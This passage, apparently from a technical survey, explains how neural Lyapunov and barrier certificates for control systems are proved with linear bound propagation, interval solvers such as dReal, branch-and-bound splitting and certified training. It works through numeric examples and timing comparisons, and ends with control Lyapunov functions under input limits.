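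Excluding a small box, as Wu and colleagues do, lets the user require a margin ζ far above the tolerances. A rounding error is then unlikely to change the answer, but a proof still requires a separate program to check the solver's bounds in exact arithmetic.

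## Proving the inequalities with linear bounds and subdivision

A mixed-integer solver begins by letting its on-off variables take fractional values, which gives a linear upper bound on each uncertain ReLU neuron. Linear bound propagation uses only linear bounds. It bounds every operation in the formula above and below by an affine function, then combines these functions into an affine bound on the whole formula. If that bound is too loose to prove the inequality, the program splits the box of states and tries again on each part. Alpha-beta-CROWN, the subject of the 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues, works this way.

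### Bounding one operation

Suppose the input x of a ReLU neuron lies in [-1, 2]. The line through the two ends of the graph, (-1, 0) and (2, 2), gives the upper bound

y ≤ (2/3)x + 2/3.

The gap between this line and the ReLU is largest at x = 0, where the line is at 0.67 and the ReLU is at 0. The lower bound y ≥ αx is valid for any α between 0 and 1.

Splitting the range at its midpoint, 0.5, tightens the bounds. On [0.5, 2] the neuron is always on, so y = x exactly. On [-1, 0.5] the upper line becomes x/3 + 1/3, and the largest gap falls to 0.33. Each further halving of the piece that contains zero also halves the gap. Splitting at zero would remove the gap in one step, but the states where a neuron's input is zero usually form a slanted surface, which a cut along one coordinate cannot match.

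Other operations have similar bounds. An affine operation is its own bound. Where a curve such as sine is concave, its chord lies below it and any tangent lies above it. The reverse holds where the curve is convex. If the range includes both kinds of curvature, the tool uses a suitable tangent for each bound.

These lines are valid only on the stated input range, so the program must first find an input range for every nonlinear operation. Of the simple ways to do this, running the whole method on the part of the formula that computes the input gives the tightest range.

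### Composing the bounds backwards

The program starts at the output and substitutes bounds until only the state variables remain. For a lower bound, it replaces an operation with its lower line if its coefficient is positive, and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative.

Take F(x) = x + 1.5 - ReLU(x) on [-1, 2]. The ReLU has a negative coefficient, so its upper line applies:

F(x) ≥ x + 1.5 - (2/3)x - 2/3 = x/3 + 5/6.

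The minimum of this lower bound is 0.5, at x = -1, which proves that F is positive. Interval arithmetic subtracts [0, 2] from [0.5, 3.5] and gets a lower bound of -1.5, which is too low to prove that F is positive.

The linear bound is better because x remains a variable until the last step, so its two occurrences can partly cancel. Backward substitution gives the exact ranges in the earlier example of ten pairs of linear layers, where interval arithmetic overestimates them by a factor of 1,024. According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

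Whether a proof succeeds can depend on the free slope α. For F(x) = ReLU(x) - x/2 + 0.1 on the same range, the lower bound is (α - 1/2)x + 0.1. Its minimum is -0.9 with α = 0 and -0.4 with α = 1, but 0.1 with α = 1/2, which is the true minimum of F. The "alpha" in the tool's name refers to optimising such slopes. The "beta" refers to multipliers it uses when it splits on a neuron's on-off status instead of on the state. Control problems usually have few state variables, so users mostly split the state.

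### Products and the gradient of V

In continuous time, the formula must also contain the gradient of V. The tool stores a formula as a computation graph, with one node for each operation. To add the gradient, it works backward from the output of V and uses the chain rule to attach a derivative node to each operation.

For V(x) = Σ a_j tanh(w_j · x + b_j), the original graph already computes each t_j = tanh(w_j · x + b_j). The new nodes compute 1 - t_j^2, multiply it by a_j and w_j, and add the results to give ∇V. Further nodes multiply each entry of ∇V by the matching entry of f and add the products, which gives the Lie derivative as a formula the program can bound like any other. If a ReLU neuron may switch inside the box, the bounds must cover both possible values of its derivative, 0 and 1.

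The extended graph contains many products of two varying quantities. If p lies in [a, b] and q in [c, d], the McCormick envelopes bound their product:

pq ≥ cp + aq - ac and pq ≥ dp + bq - bd,
pq ≤ cp + bq - bc and pq ≤ dp + aq - ad.

Each one follows from multiplying two non-negative numbers. For example, (p - a)(d - q) ≥ 0 rearranges to the last inequality. That product is also the error of the bound, so the error is at most (b - a)(d - c). Halving both ranges divides this limit by four.

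The rotation example shows the effect on a Lie derivative. On the box [0.9, 1.1]^2, the last inequality bounds its two products by

2x1(-0.1 x1 + x2) ≤ 1.84 x1 + 1.8 x2 - 1.818,
2x2(-x1 - 0.1 x2) ≤ -1.8 x1 - 2.16 x2 + 1.782.

Their sum is 0.04 x1 - 0.36 x2 - 0.036, which is at most -0.316 on the box. The true maximum is -0.324. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of +0.44, because it bounds each product separately and so misses the cancellation between them.

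In continuous time, the method's main weakness is still bounding products. Li and colleagues (2025) attribute their difficulty with higher-dimensional systems to loose bounds on the product of the gradient and the vector field. They also gave the tool direct linear bounds for the derivatives of tanh and sigmoid, because treating each derivative as a chain of simpler operations gave much looser bounds.

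### The branch-and-bound loop

To prove F(x) > 0 on a box, the tool usually proceeds as follows:

1. Search for a counterexample. Start from many states, follow the gradient towards lower values of F, and move any state that leaves the box back into it. If F is not positive at some state, return "falsified".
2. Compute one affine lower bound on the whole box. If its minimum is positive, return "verified".
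3. Otherwise split the box. Bound F on a batch of the unverified boxes in parallel, discard those with a positive bound, and split the rest.
4. Repeat step 3, searching the smaller boxes for counterexamples as well. Return "verified" when no boxes are left, or "unknown" when the time runs out.

The search in step 1 takes little compute and catches many bad candidates, but finding no violation doesn't prove that none exists. After training a controller for a quadrotor with 12 state variables, Li and colleagues often found new counterexamples by running the search for longer and from more starting points. For three systems with six variables, the search found no violations, and they label those results empirical.

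The choice of coordinate to split affects how many boxes the proof needs. The simplest rule is to cut the longest edge. Another rule cuts the coordinate with the largest |a_i|(u_i - l_i), where a_i is the coordinate's coefficient in the affine bound just computed and u_i - l_i is the box's width along that coordinate. In the rotation example on [0.5, 1.5]^2, the upper bound on the Lie derivative is 1.8 x1 - 0.2 x2 - 0.9, which can be as high as 1.7. The edges are equal, but x1 has the larger coefficient, so this rule cuts x1 and lowers the worst bound to 0.8. Cutting x2 would have lowered it further, to 0.7. The rule is a heuristic and, according to the tutorial, does not always help.

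For the "or" conditions described earlier, the tool bounds all the alternatives together and discards a box as soon as one of them has a positive lower bound. For a barrier, the condition on the surface becomes "B(x) > 0, or B(x) < 0, or ∇B(x) · f(x) > 0". In the rotation example with B = 2 - x1^2 - x2^2, the box [0, 0.5]^2 passes because B is at least 1.5 there. The box [0.9, 1.1]^2 crosses the surface, but it passes because the Lie derivative of B, which is the negative of the one bounded earlier, is at least 0.316 there.

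### How the answers differ from dReal's

dReal and alpha-beta-CROWN both over-approximate a formula on boxes and split the boxes that remain undecided. dReal's interval arithmetic loses the connection between repeated occurrences of a variable, while alpha-beta-CROWN's linear bounds keep the linear part of that connection. dReal also prunes a box to a smaller one before splitting it. Alpha-beta-CROWN originally only kept or discarded whole boxes, but a recent extension, Clip-and-Verify, uses the linear bounds to cut away parts of a box.

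The calculations for different boxes are independent and consist mostly of matrix multiplications, so a GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. In the 2025 tests on two-variable systems, checks took about four seconds, compared with between two minutes and eleven hours for dReal.

Their answers correspond only roughly:

| Situation | dReal | Alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| F is positive by a clear margin | unsat | verified |
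| F is negative somewhere | delta-sat, with a box to examine | falsified, with a violating state |
| F comes very close to zero | unsat or delta-sat | any of its three answers |

The table assumes enough time and, for dReal, a δ smaller than the margin. With enough time and exact arithmetic, the loop can decide the first two situations. If the minimum of F is positive, the error of the bounds eventually falls below that minimum as the boxes shrink. If F is negative at some state, it is also negative on a small ball around that state, and one of the boxes will eventually lie inside the ball.

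The loop may run forever when the minimum is exactly zero. In that case, dReal's δ lets it stop and answer delta-sat. Alpha-beta-CROWN has no such rule and returns "unknown" at the time limit. It can run dReal scripts, including their δ setting, after a one-line change, but Li and colleagues state no theorem about what δ guarantees in alpha-beta-CROWN.

### Equality at the equilibrium and the output tolerance

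A Lyapunov decrease condition holds with equality at the equilibrium, so the loop cannot finish there, and the boxes it needs become very small nearby. In the rotation example, the error of the product bounds on a square of width w is at most 4.4w^2, while the Lie derivative at distance r from the origin is -0.2r^2. A square therefore passes if its width is below about r/5, but a square with the origin inside it never passes.

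Users can get past this point by loosening the condition slightly. In a discrete-time example with κ = 0.1, Li and colleagues require

V(g(x)) - (1 - κ)V(x) < 10^-6.

In the rotation example, with a tolerance of 10^-6 on the Lie derivative, a square around the origin passes once its width is about 0.0005. Reaching that width from [-1, 1]^2 takes about twelve halvings along each coordinate.

The tolerance loosens the condition to be proved, so "verified" is easier to obtain but proves less, whereas dReal's δ loosens the counterexample query, so unsat is harder to obtain but still rules out every exact counterexample. The inequality above proves only that V falls to about 10^-6/κ, or 10^-5, as long as the state stays in the box. For V = x^2, |x| could still be as large as about 0.003. The tool's interface accepts only strict inequalities, so a user who wants to prove "at most zero" must either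 add a tolerance or prove "less than zero".

The alternative is again to leave out a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. According to the 2025 paper by Li and colleagues, *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* excludes a rectangle. Li and colleagues instead exclude the sublevel set V ≤ c1 used in their theorem described earlier.

### Training candidates on their bounds

Training on counterexamples reduces the violation at individual states but does not directly tighten the bounds, so a correct candidate can still need an enormous number of boxes. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues train on the bounds themselves. They can do this because the bounds come from ordinary arithmetic on the network's weights, so a program can compute how changing the weights would affect the bounds.

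Their training set consists of boxes that cover the whole region. The main penalty for each box is the proven upper bound on the violation, if that bound is positive. After each pass through the training set, the program halves each unverified box along the coordinate that gives the two halves the lowest total penalty. A small additional penalty comes from searching each box for actual counterexamples. Another penalty applies when too few random states have V below the chosen level, because the network could otherwise satisfy the condition by making V large almost everywhere, which would leave a negligible region of attraction.

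For a planar quadrotor with six state variables, the training set grew from 46,336 boxes to about 29 million. By the end, 95.6% of the boxes passed without further splitting, and alpha-beta-CROWN verified the rest. This final check took 144 seconds starting from the whole region and 49 seconds starting from the training boxes.

The counterexample-trained controller from *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* took 1.1 hours to check and had a certified region one sixteenth the size. But certified training took 1.5 hours instead of 8 minutes, so training and checking together took slightly longer. On a harder quadrotor problem, in which the controller receives only lidar measurements and the check covers eight variables, certified training cut the total from 9.0 hours to 2.8. The 2026 tutorial claims a smaller gain for the planar quadrotor, with checking about five times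 faster.

These results are for discrete time, so the program did not have to bound a gradient. For both quadrotors, V was a quadratic function, and the neural networks were the controller and, in the lidar problem, a state estimator. Shi and colleagues list the restriction to low-dimensional systems as a limitation, and suggest splitting on neurons during training to handle higher-dimensional ones.

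### Set-based training of barriers

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) removes the separate check. It passes zonotopes, instead of affine bounds, through the network. A zonotope is the set of points c + β1 g1 + ... + βq gq, where c is a centre, the g's are fixed vectors, and each weight β lies between -1 and 1. A linear layer maps a zonotope exactly to another one, while a nonlinear layer adds new vectors to cover the approximation error. The original weights carry through from input to output, which preserves linear dependence much as affine bounds do.

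Each training step computes three things:

- a lower bound on B over the initial states and an upper bound over the unsafe states,
- a collection of zonotopes that together cover the surface B = 0,
- a lower bound on the Lie derivative over each of those zonotopes.

To cover the surface where B = 0, the program repeatedly splits the state space and discards the pieces where B cannot be zero. The training loss is the sum of the amounts by which the bounds miss their required values, so training to zero loss proves that all three barrier conditions hold.

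The method succeeded in all ten runs on each of 13 test systems, which had up to nine state variables. However, Kranzlmüller and colleagues chose the network separately for each system, and for every system with four or more variables they used a single linear layer, which makes the barrier an affine function, as in Fossil's eight-variable example. The networks with hidden layers all had two or three inputs.

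In their comparison of architectures, the single-layer network always succeeded on a linear system with four variables. Networks with one or two hidden layers succeeded in 30% to 90% of runs, depending on the settings, and took much longer. On a two-variable system with an exponential and a sine, only networks with hidden layers succeeded.

The nine-variable result also covers each trajectory only until it leaves the box, which happens within about 0.62 units of time. This is because the first state variable increases at a rate of at least 0.97 throughout the box, and the box is only 0.6 wide in that direction.

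## How the cost grows with state dimension and network size

Each extra state variable multiplies the number of boxes a checker needs to cover the region. Extra neurons and layers increase the computation by adding on-off cases or by loosening the bounds, which requires smaller boxes.

### State dimension

A checker that covers [-1, 1]^n with boxes of side 0.05 needs 40 boxes along each coordinate, which makes 1,600 boxes for n = 2, about 4 billion for n = 6 and about 10^16 for n = 10. At a million boxes per second, the six-dimensional grid takes a little over an hour and the ten-dimensional one about 330 years. A computer a thousand times faster can handle fewer than two extra state variables in the same time.

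The necessary box size depends on how quickly the bounds tighten as boxes shrink. For a smooth function on a box of width w, the error of interval arithmetic shrinks in proportion to w, while the error of good linear bounds shrinks in proportion to w^2. Ignoring constants, checking an inequality that holds by a margin of 0.01 requires boxes of width 0.01 with interval arithmetic and 0.1 with linear bounds. A unit cube in two dimensions then takes 10,000 boxes with interval arithmetic and 100 with linear bounds. In six dimensions the counts are 10^12 and 10^6, so the advantage of linear bounds grows with the dimension. For ReLU neurons that may switch inside a box, however, the error of linear bounds shrinks only in proportion to w.

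### Where adaptive splitting helps

Branch and bound rarely needs a uniform grid, because it splits a box only where the bound is inconclusive. In the rotation example, a square at distance r from the origin passes once its width is about r/5. We can divide [-1, 1]^2 into ten square rings, each half the size of the one around it. Repeated halving covers each ring with 768 squares of width r/8, where r is the distance from the origin to the ring's inner edge. The ten rings need 7,680 squares and leave a hole of half-width 0.001 around the origin. A uniform grid of the smallest squares would need 268 million.

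Adaptive splitting therefore makes a small hole practical, but the number of boxes still grows with dimension. If boxes of the same relative width were enough in six dimensions, each ring would need about a billion of them.

In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), Yang, Dai and colleagues changed alpha-beta-CROWN's splitting rule to favour cuts at the equilibrium, where the margin shrinks to zero. They also recommend choosing a box that the certified set nearly fills, because verification takes more work when a large box surrounds a small set.

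A thin margin along the edge of the region of attraction takes more computation to check than one at the equilibrium, because the edge is a surface rather than a point. In the grid of boxes with side 0.05, the outermost layer contains 10% of the boxes in two dimensions, 26% in six and 40% in ten. If the checker needs boxes of that size along the whole edge, using larger boxes in the interior saves little.

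Measurements on a system with ten state variables show how much the margin matters. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *LyZNet*, present a tool that trains neural Lyapunov functions and checks them with dReal. For this system they used the quadratic function V = |x|^2/2 and the test near the origin described earlier, 2‖P Dg(x)‖ ≤ r, with r close to 1. On a ball of radius R, the left side is at most 0.2R. The tool looked for the largest ball that passes the test and fits in a given box:

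| Box | Radius of the largest ball | Margin at its edge | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| [-1, 1]^10 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.19 s |
| [-4, 4]^10 | 4 | 0.2 | 4.3 s |
| [-10, 10]^10 | 5 | 0 | unfinished after 12 hours |

The radius and margin in the last row come from the formula because the run returned no result. Every row used the same dynamics, function and solver. The difficulty in the last row is probably due mainly to the vanishing margin, though Liu and colleagues attribute it to the larger domain. In the first two rows, the box limits the ball, and the inequality holds comfortably at the ball's edge. In the last row, the search has to test levels at which the inequality barely holds.

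### Neurons and layers

A checker that splits on the on-off status of ReLU neurons may have to check up to 2^k cases for k undecided neurons, regardless of the state dimension. With 32 undecided neurons, the maximum number of cases is about the number of boxes in the six-dimensional grid, and with 53 it is about the number in the ten-dimensional grid. Splitting the state is usually better when there are few state variables and the network is large. It also determines the on-off status of many neurons, because a neuron's input varies less over a smaller box.

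The state dimension also limits how many on-off patterns can occur. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a flat surface, and k such surfaces cut n-dimensional space into at most

1 + k + C(k, 2) + ... + C(k, n)

pieces, where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the k neurons. For 50 neurons, the limit is 1,276 pieces in two dimensions, 18 million in six and 13 billion in ten, compared with 2^50, or about 10^15, conceivable patterns. This helps explain why a method that lists activation regions can handle a very wide network when the system has only two state variables.

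Each layer of a tanh network loosens the bounds, although there are no on-off cases to check. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis*, report how long dReal took with three network sizes on two-variable Van der Pol oscillators. It took about 60 seconds for two layers of 20 neurons, about 200 seconds for two layers of 30, and about 2,000 seconds for three layers of 10, although that network had the fewest neurons. The networks also differ in their trained weights, but the result is consistent with how interval arithmetic works, since a third layer mixes the variables once more and adds another factor to the Lie derivative.

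The computation needed for these checks affects which networks researchers train. In their longer paper on physics-informed networks, Liu and colleagues chose networks small enough for dReal to check, and they recommend at most two layers of 30 neurons or three layers of 10.

Checking is harder when the controller cannot measure the whole state, because both the number of variables and the total network size increase. Yang and colleagues add a second network, an observer, which estimates the state from the available measurements. The checker must then treat the estimation error as extra variables. A pendulum whose controller measures only the angle has four variables instead of two, so a grid of boxes with side 0.05 grows from 1,600 boxes to 2.56 million. The formula also contains the observer, whose output feeds into the controller and then into the dynamics. Yang and colleagues argue that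 SMT solvers struggle with such nested functions, and that this is why earlier work using these solvers produced only simple controllers.

### Timings for different checkers

The first three rows of this table come from the longer paper by Liu and colleagues, and the last three from Zhang and colleagues' 2023 work on ReLU barriers:

| System | State variables | Hidden neurons | Checker | Time | Outcome |
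|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol | 2 | 30, 30 (tanh) | dReal | 973 s | passed |
| Stiffer Van der Pol | 2 | 30, 30 (tanh) | dReal | 442 s | passed |
| Two-machine power system | 2 | 30, 30 (tanh) | dReal | 3,375 s | passed |
| Polynomial system | 2 | 32 (ReLU) | dReal | 1.3 s | finished |
| Polynomial system | 2 | 64 (ReLU) | dReal | over 3 h | unfinished |
| Polynomial system | 2 | 1,024 (ReLU) | listing of regions | 108 s | passed |

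Times from the two papers are not directly comparable. Liu and colleagues used a 2020 laptop with a four-core processor and no GPU, and their times cover a whole search for the largest certified level, which calls the solver repeatedly.

The first three rows have the same dimension, network size and checker, yet the slowest check took almost eight times as long as the fastest. The slowest was for the power system, whose dynamics contain a sine. The extra time produced a much larger certified region, with 82% coverage in the LyZNet tests against 19% for a sum-of-squares polynomial of degree six. Liu and colleagues also checked a neural function for the ten-variable system in 356 seconds, less than any of their three two-variable checks took. They had to keep that network simple, and it certified a smaller region than the quadratic function did.

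The most direct comparison of dReal and bound propagation is in the 2025 paper by Li and colleagues, who report that alpha-beta-CROWN was between 40 and 10,000 times faster than dReal on the continuous-time systems they could formally verify. This ratio compares the complete procedures, so it combines the effects of linear bounds, the GPU and the single-run adjustment of levels described earlier, without showing how much each contributed.

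The ratio also cannot be extrapolated to larger systems. It would stay constant if the number of boxes grew by the same factor for both checkers with each added variable. It would grow if linear bounds allow wider boxes, as the calculation with a margin of 0.01 suggests. But alpha-beta-CROWN took about 58 hours on the six-variable quadrotor check described earlier, so neither tool avoids the growth with dimension.

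### Splitting a system into small checks

A system that consists of weakly connected parts offers a way around this growth. Divide the state into groups x_1, ..., x_l, and write the dynamics of group i as

x_i' = f_i(x_i) + Σ_j G_ij(x_i, x_j),

where f_i describes the group on its own and G_ij describes the influence of group j. Suppose that each group on its own has a Lyapunov function V_i. Together these functions form a vector Lyapunov function, an idea that control theorists introduced in the 1960s. Liu and colleagues train a small neural network for each V_i and use dReal to check that the groups remain stable when connected.

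The candidate region is the set of states where V_i(x_i) ≤ v_i for every group. The coupling condition requires, for each group i and some η > 0,

∇V_i(x_i) · (f_i(x_i) + Σ_j G_ij(x_i, x_j)) ≤ -η

whenever c_i ≤ V_i(x_i) ≤ v_i and every other group is within its own limit. To leave the region, a trajectory would have to carry some V_i above v_i while the other groups were still within their limits, but V_i is falling there. The region is therefore forward invariant, and every V_i reaches c_i in finite time and stays at or below it.

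This condition still involves every group that influences group i, so Liu and colleagues split it again. For each connection, dReal proves that ∇V_i · G_ij is at most some number g_ij. A separate check on group i alone then proves

∇V_i(x_i) · f_i(x_i) + Σ_j g_ij ≤ -η.

If each group has two variables, no query has more than four variables, however many groups there are. The number of queries grows with the number of connections between groups, not exponentially with the state dimension.

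Near the equilibrium, Liu and colleagues use a quadratic V_i for each group. Bounds on the matrices of partial derivatives, like those in the earlier test near the origin, give constants λ_ij such that

V_i' ≤ λ_ii V_i + Σ_j λ_ij V_j,

where the sum runs over the other groups and its coefficients are non-negative. If there are positive levels p_i for which λ_ii p_i + Σ_j λ_ij p_j is negative for every i, every trajectory that starts with V_i ≤ p_i in all groups converges to the equilibrium. Each group's own decay must outweigh everything that the other groups could add.

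### What decomposition loses, and sometimes gains

The coupling condition assumes that every connection acts in the worst direction, which can make the check fail on a stable system. For example, the rotation example can be split into its two variables, with V_1 = x1^2 and V_2 = x2^2. The rate of change of V_1 is -0.2x1^2 + 2x1x2. If |x1| may reach a and |x2| may reach b, this is negative at |x1| = a for every allowed x2 only if b is less than a/10. The same argument for V_2 requires a to be less than b/10. The two conditions cannot both hold, so the split check cannot prove stability. The coupling terms cancel in the rate of change of V_1 + V_2, so this sum proves stability on the whole plane.

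If the coupling coefficient were 0.05 instead of 1 in both equations, the split would work. With a = b, the rate of change of V_1 at the limit would be at most -0.2a^2 + 0.1a^2, which is negative. The split would certify a square instead of a disc.

In higher dimensions, this difference in shape can favor decomposition. Liu and colleagues also split their ten-variable system into five pairs and into ten single variables. On [-4, 4]^10, checking the whole system certified a ball of radius 4, which fills 0.25% of the box. Checking the five pairs certified a product of five discs, which fills about 30%, and checking the single variables certified essentially the entire box. On [-10, 10]^10, checking the whole system had not finished after 12 hours, while the pairs took 2 seconds and the single variables about 28 seconds.

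With single variables, the certified region was essentially [-5, 5]^10. The first equation, x1' = -x1 + 0.5x2 - 0.1x9^2, rules out a larger cube. At a corner with x1 = x2 = -R and x9 = R, x1' is 0.5R - 0.1R^2. x1 moves back towards zero only if this is positive, which requires R to be below 5.

The pairs also stopped at radius 5, but because of the test rather than the dynamics. With V = (x1^2 + x2^2)/2, the terms that link x1 and x2 cancel in the rate of change of V (its Lie derivative). On the edge of a disc of radius R, this rate is at most -R^2 + 0.1R^3, which is negative for every R below 10. The tool's test near the origin is stricter because it bounds a matrix of derivatives instead of the Lie derivative. Doubling the radius of every disc would multiply the volume of the region by 1,024.

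For neural functions, the largest test was a network of ten Van der Pol oscillators with 20 state variables in total. Each oscillator had only a few connections, with strengths between -0.1 and 0.1. Liu and colleagues first certified a level for each oscillator alone, then multiplied all ten levels by a common factor until the coupling condition held:

| Connections | Hidden neurons in each V_i | Largest factor that passed | Time |
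|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer | 20, 20 | 0.27 | 5.1 h |
| Fewer | 30, 30 | 0.33 | 10.7 h |
| Fewer | 10, 10, 10 | 0.29 | 12.9 h |
| More | 20, 20 | none | 0.8 h |
| More | 30, 30 | 0.23 | 10.0 h |
| More | 10, 10, 10 | 0.21 | 9.9 h |

These times are for a server with 32 processor cores and include repeated checks at different levels. Sum-of-squares polynomials reached factors of only 0.15 and 0.09, although for a single oscillator they certified regions about as large as the networks did.

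A factor of 0.33 is a large reduction in 20 dimensions. If each V_i grew with the square of the distance from the origin, the factor would cut the area for each oscillator to 33% of its original value and the volume of the combined region to about 1/65,000. Some of this reduction may be unavoidable, because the connected system need not be stable on the whole product of the original regions.

### The largest continuous-time certificates

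Among the continuous-time neural certificates discussed so far, the one for the 20-variable oscillator network from 2024 has the highest state dimension. The check was possible because the network's connections are weak and sparse, which let dReal work with at most four variables at a time. Liu and colleagues think existing solvers could not check the whole system at once.

The widest network is Zhang and colleagues' ReLU barrier from 2023, which has 1,024 neurons but is for a system with only two state variables. In 2024, SEEV handled eight state variables with a network of four layers of 16 neurons. Both methods depend on ReLU networks being affine on each region.

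For smooth networks on systems that don't split into parts, Li and colleagues reached six state variables in their 2025 quadrotor check, but they proved only forward invariance. Kranzlmüller and colleagues trained a nine-variable barrier in 2026, but it is an affine function with no hidden layer.

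## Checking that a suitable control input exists at every state

The checks described so far mostly treat the controller as part of the vector field. Before choosing a controller, a designer can ask a weaker question: does every state have some allowed input that gives the certificate the rate of change it needs? Write the dynamics as

x' = f(x) + g(x)u,

where u is the control input, U is the set of inputs that the actuators can deliver, and f describes the motion when u = 0. V is a control Lyapunov function on a region if it is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, and if every non-zero state x in the region has an input u in U with

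∇V(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) < 0.

B is a control barrier function if it is negative at the unsafe states, and if every state with B(x) ≥ 0 has an input u in U with

∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ -αB(x).

### A counterexample has to defeat every input

The new conditions have the form "for every state there is an input", which changes the counterexample query:

| Controller | Claim | Counterexample query |
|---|---|---|
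| Fixed, u = π(x) | At every x, V falls. | Is there an x at which V does not fall? |
| Not chosen | At every x, V falls for some u in U. | Is there an x at which V does not fall for any u in U? |

The second query contains "for every u" inside "there is an x", but the solvers described so far accept only "there is". Adding u to the list of variables would make the solver look for a state and an input for which V does not fall. This would test whether every input works, but the certificate needs only one suitable input at each state.

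For the system x' = x + u with u between -1 and 1, the function V = x^2 has Lie derivative 2x(x + u). At x = 0.5, the derivative is 1.5 for u = 1 and -0.5 for u = -1. The pair x = 0.5, u = 1 is not a counterexample, because u = -1 makes V decrease at the same state.

Fixing a controller removes the inner "for every", but it makes the claim stronger. Suppose training produces u = -tanh(x). This controller respects the limits and always pushes towards the origin, but too weakly. Since |tanh(x)| < |x|, V rises at every non-zero state. With u = -tanh(2x), V falls for 0 < |x| < 0.957. On that region, a solver would correctly reject V with the first controller and accept it with the second. A failed check with a fixed controller therefore doesn't show that V is invalid as a control Lyapunov function. Ledesma Martin and Pauli call their V a control Lyapunov function, but their program does this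 kind of check, certifying V together with one trained controller.

### Checking only the vertices

If U is a polytope (the set of all weighted averages of finitely many points), a check at each vertex can replace the inner quantifier. At a given state, the Lie derivative is an affine function of u, so its minimum over U is at a vertex. Therefore, if any input in U makes V decrease, at least one vertex does too.

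In the example, the vertices are -1 and 1. The two conditions are

The inequality 2x(x - 1) < 0 holds for 0 < x < 1, and 2x(x + 1) < 0 holds for -1 < x < 0.

Together they certify 0 < |x| < 1. No larger region is possible, because for every allowed input x' = x + u is at least zero when x ≥ 1 and at most zero when x ≤ -1. The counterexample query is now whether both products are non-negative at any single state, which any of the earlier solvers can answer.

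*Convex synthesis and verification of control-Lyapunov and barrier functions with input constraints* (2022) uses input sets of this kind for polynomial systems. The sublevel set gives an inner approximation of the stabilizable region, which is the set of states from which some sequence of inputs leads to the origin. This region differs from a region of attraction, which is defined for one particular controller.

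For barriers, Li and colleagues state the vertex reduction as an "or" condition on a box that contains the whole set B ≥ 0. At every state of the box, either B is negative or the largest value over the vertices of ∇B · (f + gu) + αB is at least zero. Take B = 0.81 - x^2 and α = 1 in the same example. The condition for an input u is

0.81 - 3x^2 - 2xu ≥ 0.

The condition holds from x = -0.28 to 0.95 with u = -1, and from x = -0.95 to 0.28 with u = 1. Neither vertex of the input set works on all of [-0.9, 0.9], but u = 1 works on [-0.9, 0] and u = -1 works on [0, 0.9], so one split at zero is enough.

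Checking only the vertices of the input set is exact at a single state, but not when a checker looks for one input that works on a whole box of states. On the box [-0.5, 0.5], each of the two vertex inputs violates the condition at some state, while u = 0 satisfies it at every state. Adding a few interior inputs to the list of alternatives is always sound and can reduce the number of boxes the checker has to split.

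If each of a system's m inputs has its own upper and lower limit, the set of allowed inputs has 2^m vertices, or 1,024 for ten inputs. The checker doesn't have to list them, because each input u_j contributes a separate term, c_j(x)u_j, so the checker can choose between the two limits separately for each input.

### Unlimited inputs

If u can be any real number, there are no vertices, but the condition becomes simpler. Wherever ∇V · g is non-zero, a large enough input makes V fall as fast as desired. Only the states where the input has no effect on V remain, and there V has to fall on its own. The query is therefore

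is there an x ≠ 0 with ∇V(x) · g(x) = 0 and ∇V(x) · f(x) ≥ 0?

With several inputs, the equation must hold for each of them.

A mass pushed by a force u follows x1' = x2 and x2' = u. The function x1^2 + x2^2 is not a control Lyapunov function for this system, because its Lie derivative is zero on the line x2 = 0 whatever the input. For V = x1^2 + x1x2 + x2^2, the input has no effect on the Lie derivative where x1 + 2x2 = 0. There ∇V · f = (2x1 + x2)x2 = -3x2^2, which is negative except at the origin, so V is a control Lyapunov function on the whole plane.

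A delta-complete solver loosens the equation to |x1 + 2x2| ≤ δ, which turns the line into a band, and loosens the inequality to (2x1 + x2)x2 ≥ -δ. With δ = 0.001, the only states that satisfy both lie within about 0.041 of the origin. A hole of radius 0.06 excludes all of these states, even after the solver loosens the hole's constraint, so the solver must return unsat.

An unsat result does not bound the required input, since states just off the line may need very large forces. The user can get a bound by replacing the line in the query with a band around it. On the square [-1, 1]^2, outside a disc of radius 0.11, V falls without any input wherever |x1 + 2x2| ≤ 0.1. In the rest of the square, where |x1 + 2x2| > 0.1, ∇V · f is at most 3, so a force of 3/0.1 = 30 in the right direction is enough.

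### When the vertices are not enough

The vertex argument relies on the dynamics being affine in u. For x' = x(2u^2 - 1) with u between -1 and 1, V = x^2 rises at both vertices but falls for u = 0. A vertex check would reject this valid V, though it would never accept an invalid one, since any vertex that works is an allowed input.

The argument also applies only to a single inequality. A designer usually wants one input that makes V fall and keeps B non-negative, and checking the two conditions separately does not prove that such an input exists. Even if one exists, there may be none among the vertices. If V falls only for u < 0.2 and the barrier condition holds only for u > -0.2, then u = 0 satisfies both, while the vertices -1 and 1 each violate one.

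For such cases the solver has to handle "there is an x such that for every u" directly. Kong and colleagues extended the search in dReal to formulas of this form. Earlier programs for such problems alternate between two solvers: one proposes a value of x, and the other tries to refute it with a value of u. On the real numbers, this loop can go on proposing values that differ from the last one by almost nothing. Kong and colleagues therefore work with boxes of x instead of single values. Applied to a control Lyapunov function, their algorithm runs as follows:

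1. Take a box of states that might be counterexamples.
2. Search for an input that makes V fall at some state in the box.
3. If there is one, hold it fixed, prune away states at which it makes V fall, and return to step 2.
4. If there is none, return delta-sat if the box is small enough. Otherwise halve it and continue with both halves.

If no boxes are left, the answer is unsat, and every state has a suitable input.

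For x' = x + u, suppose the box of states is initially [0.03, 0.9] and step 2 finds u = -0.5. This input makes V fall for x below 0.5, so the box shrinks to [0.5, 0.9]. If the next input is -0.8, the box shrinks to [0.8, 0.9], and u = -1 then empties it. Kong and colleagues shorten such sequences with a local optimiser, which adjusts each input the solver finds so that it refutes the states more strongly. Here the optimiser would change -0.5 to -1, which empties the box in one step.

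### Two error bounds instead of one

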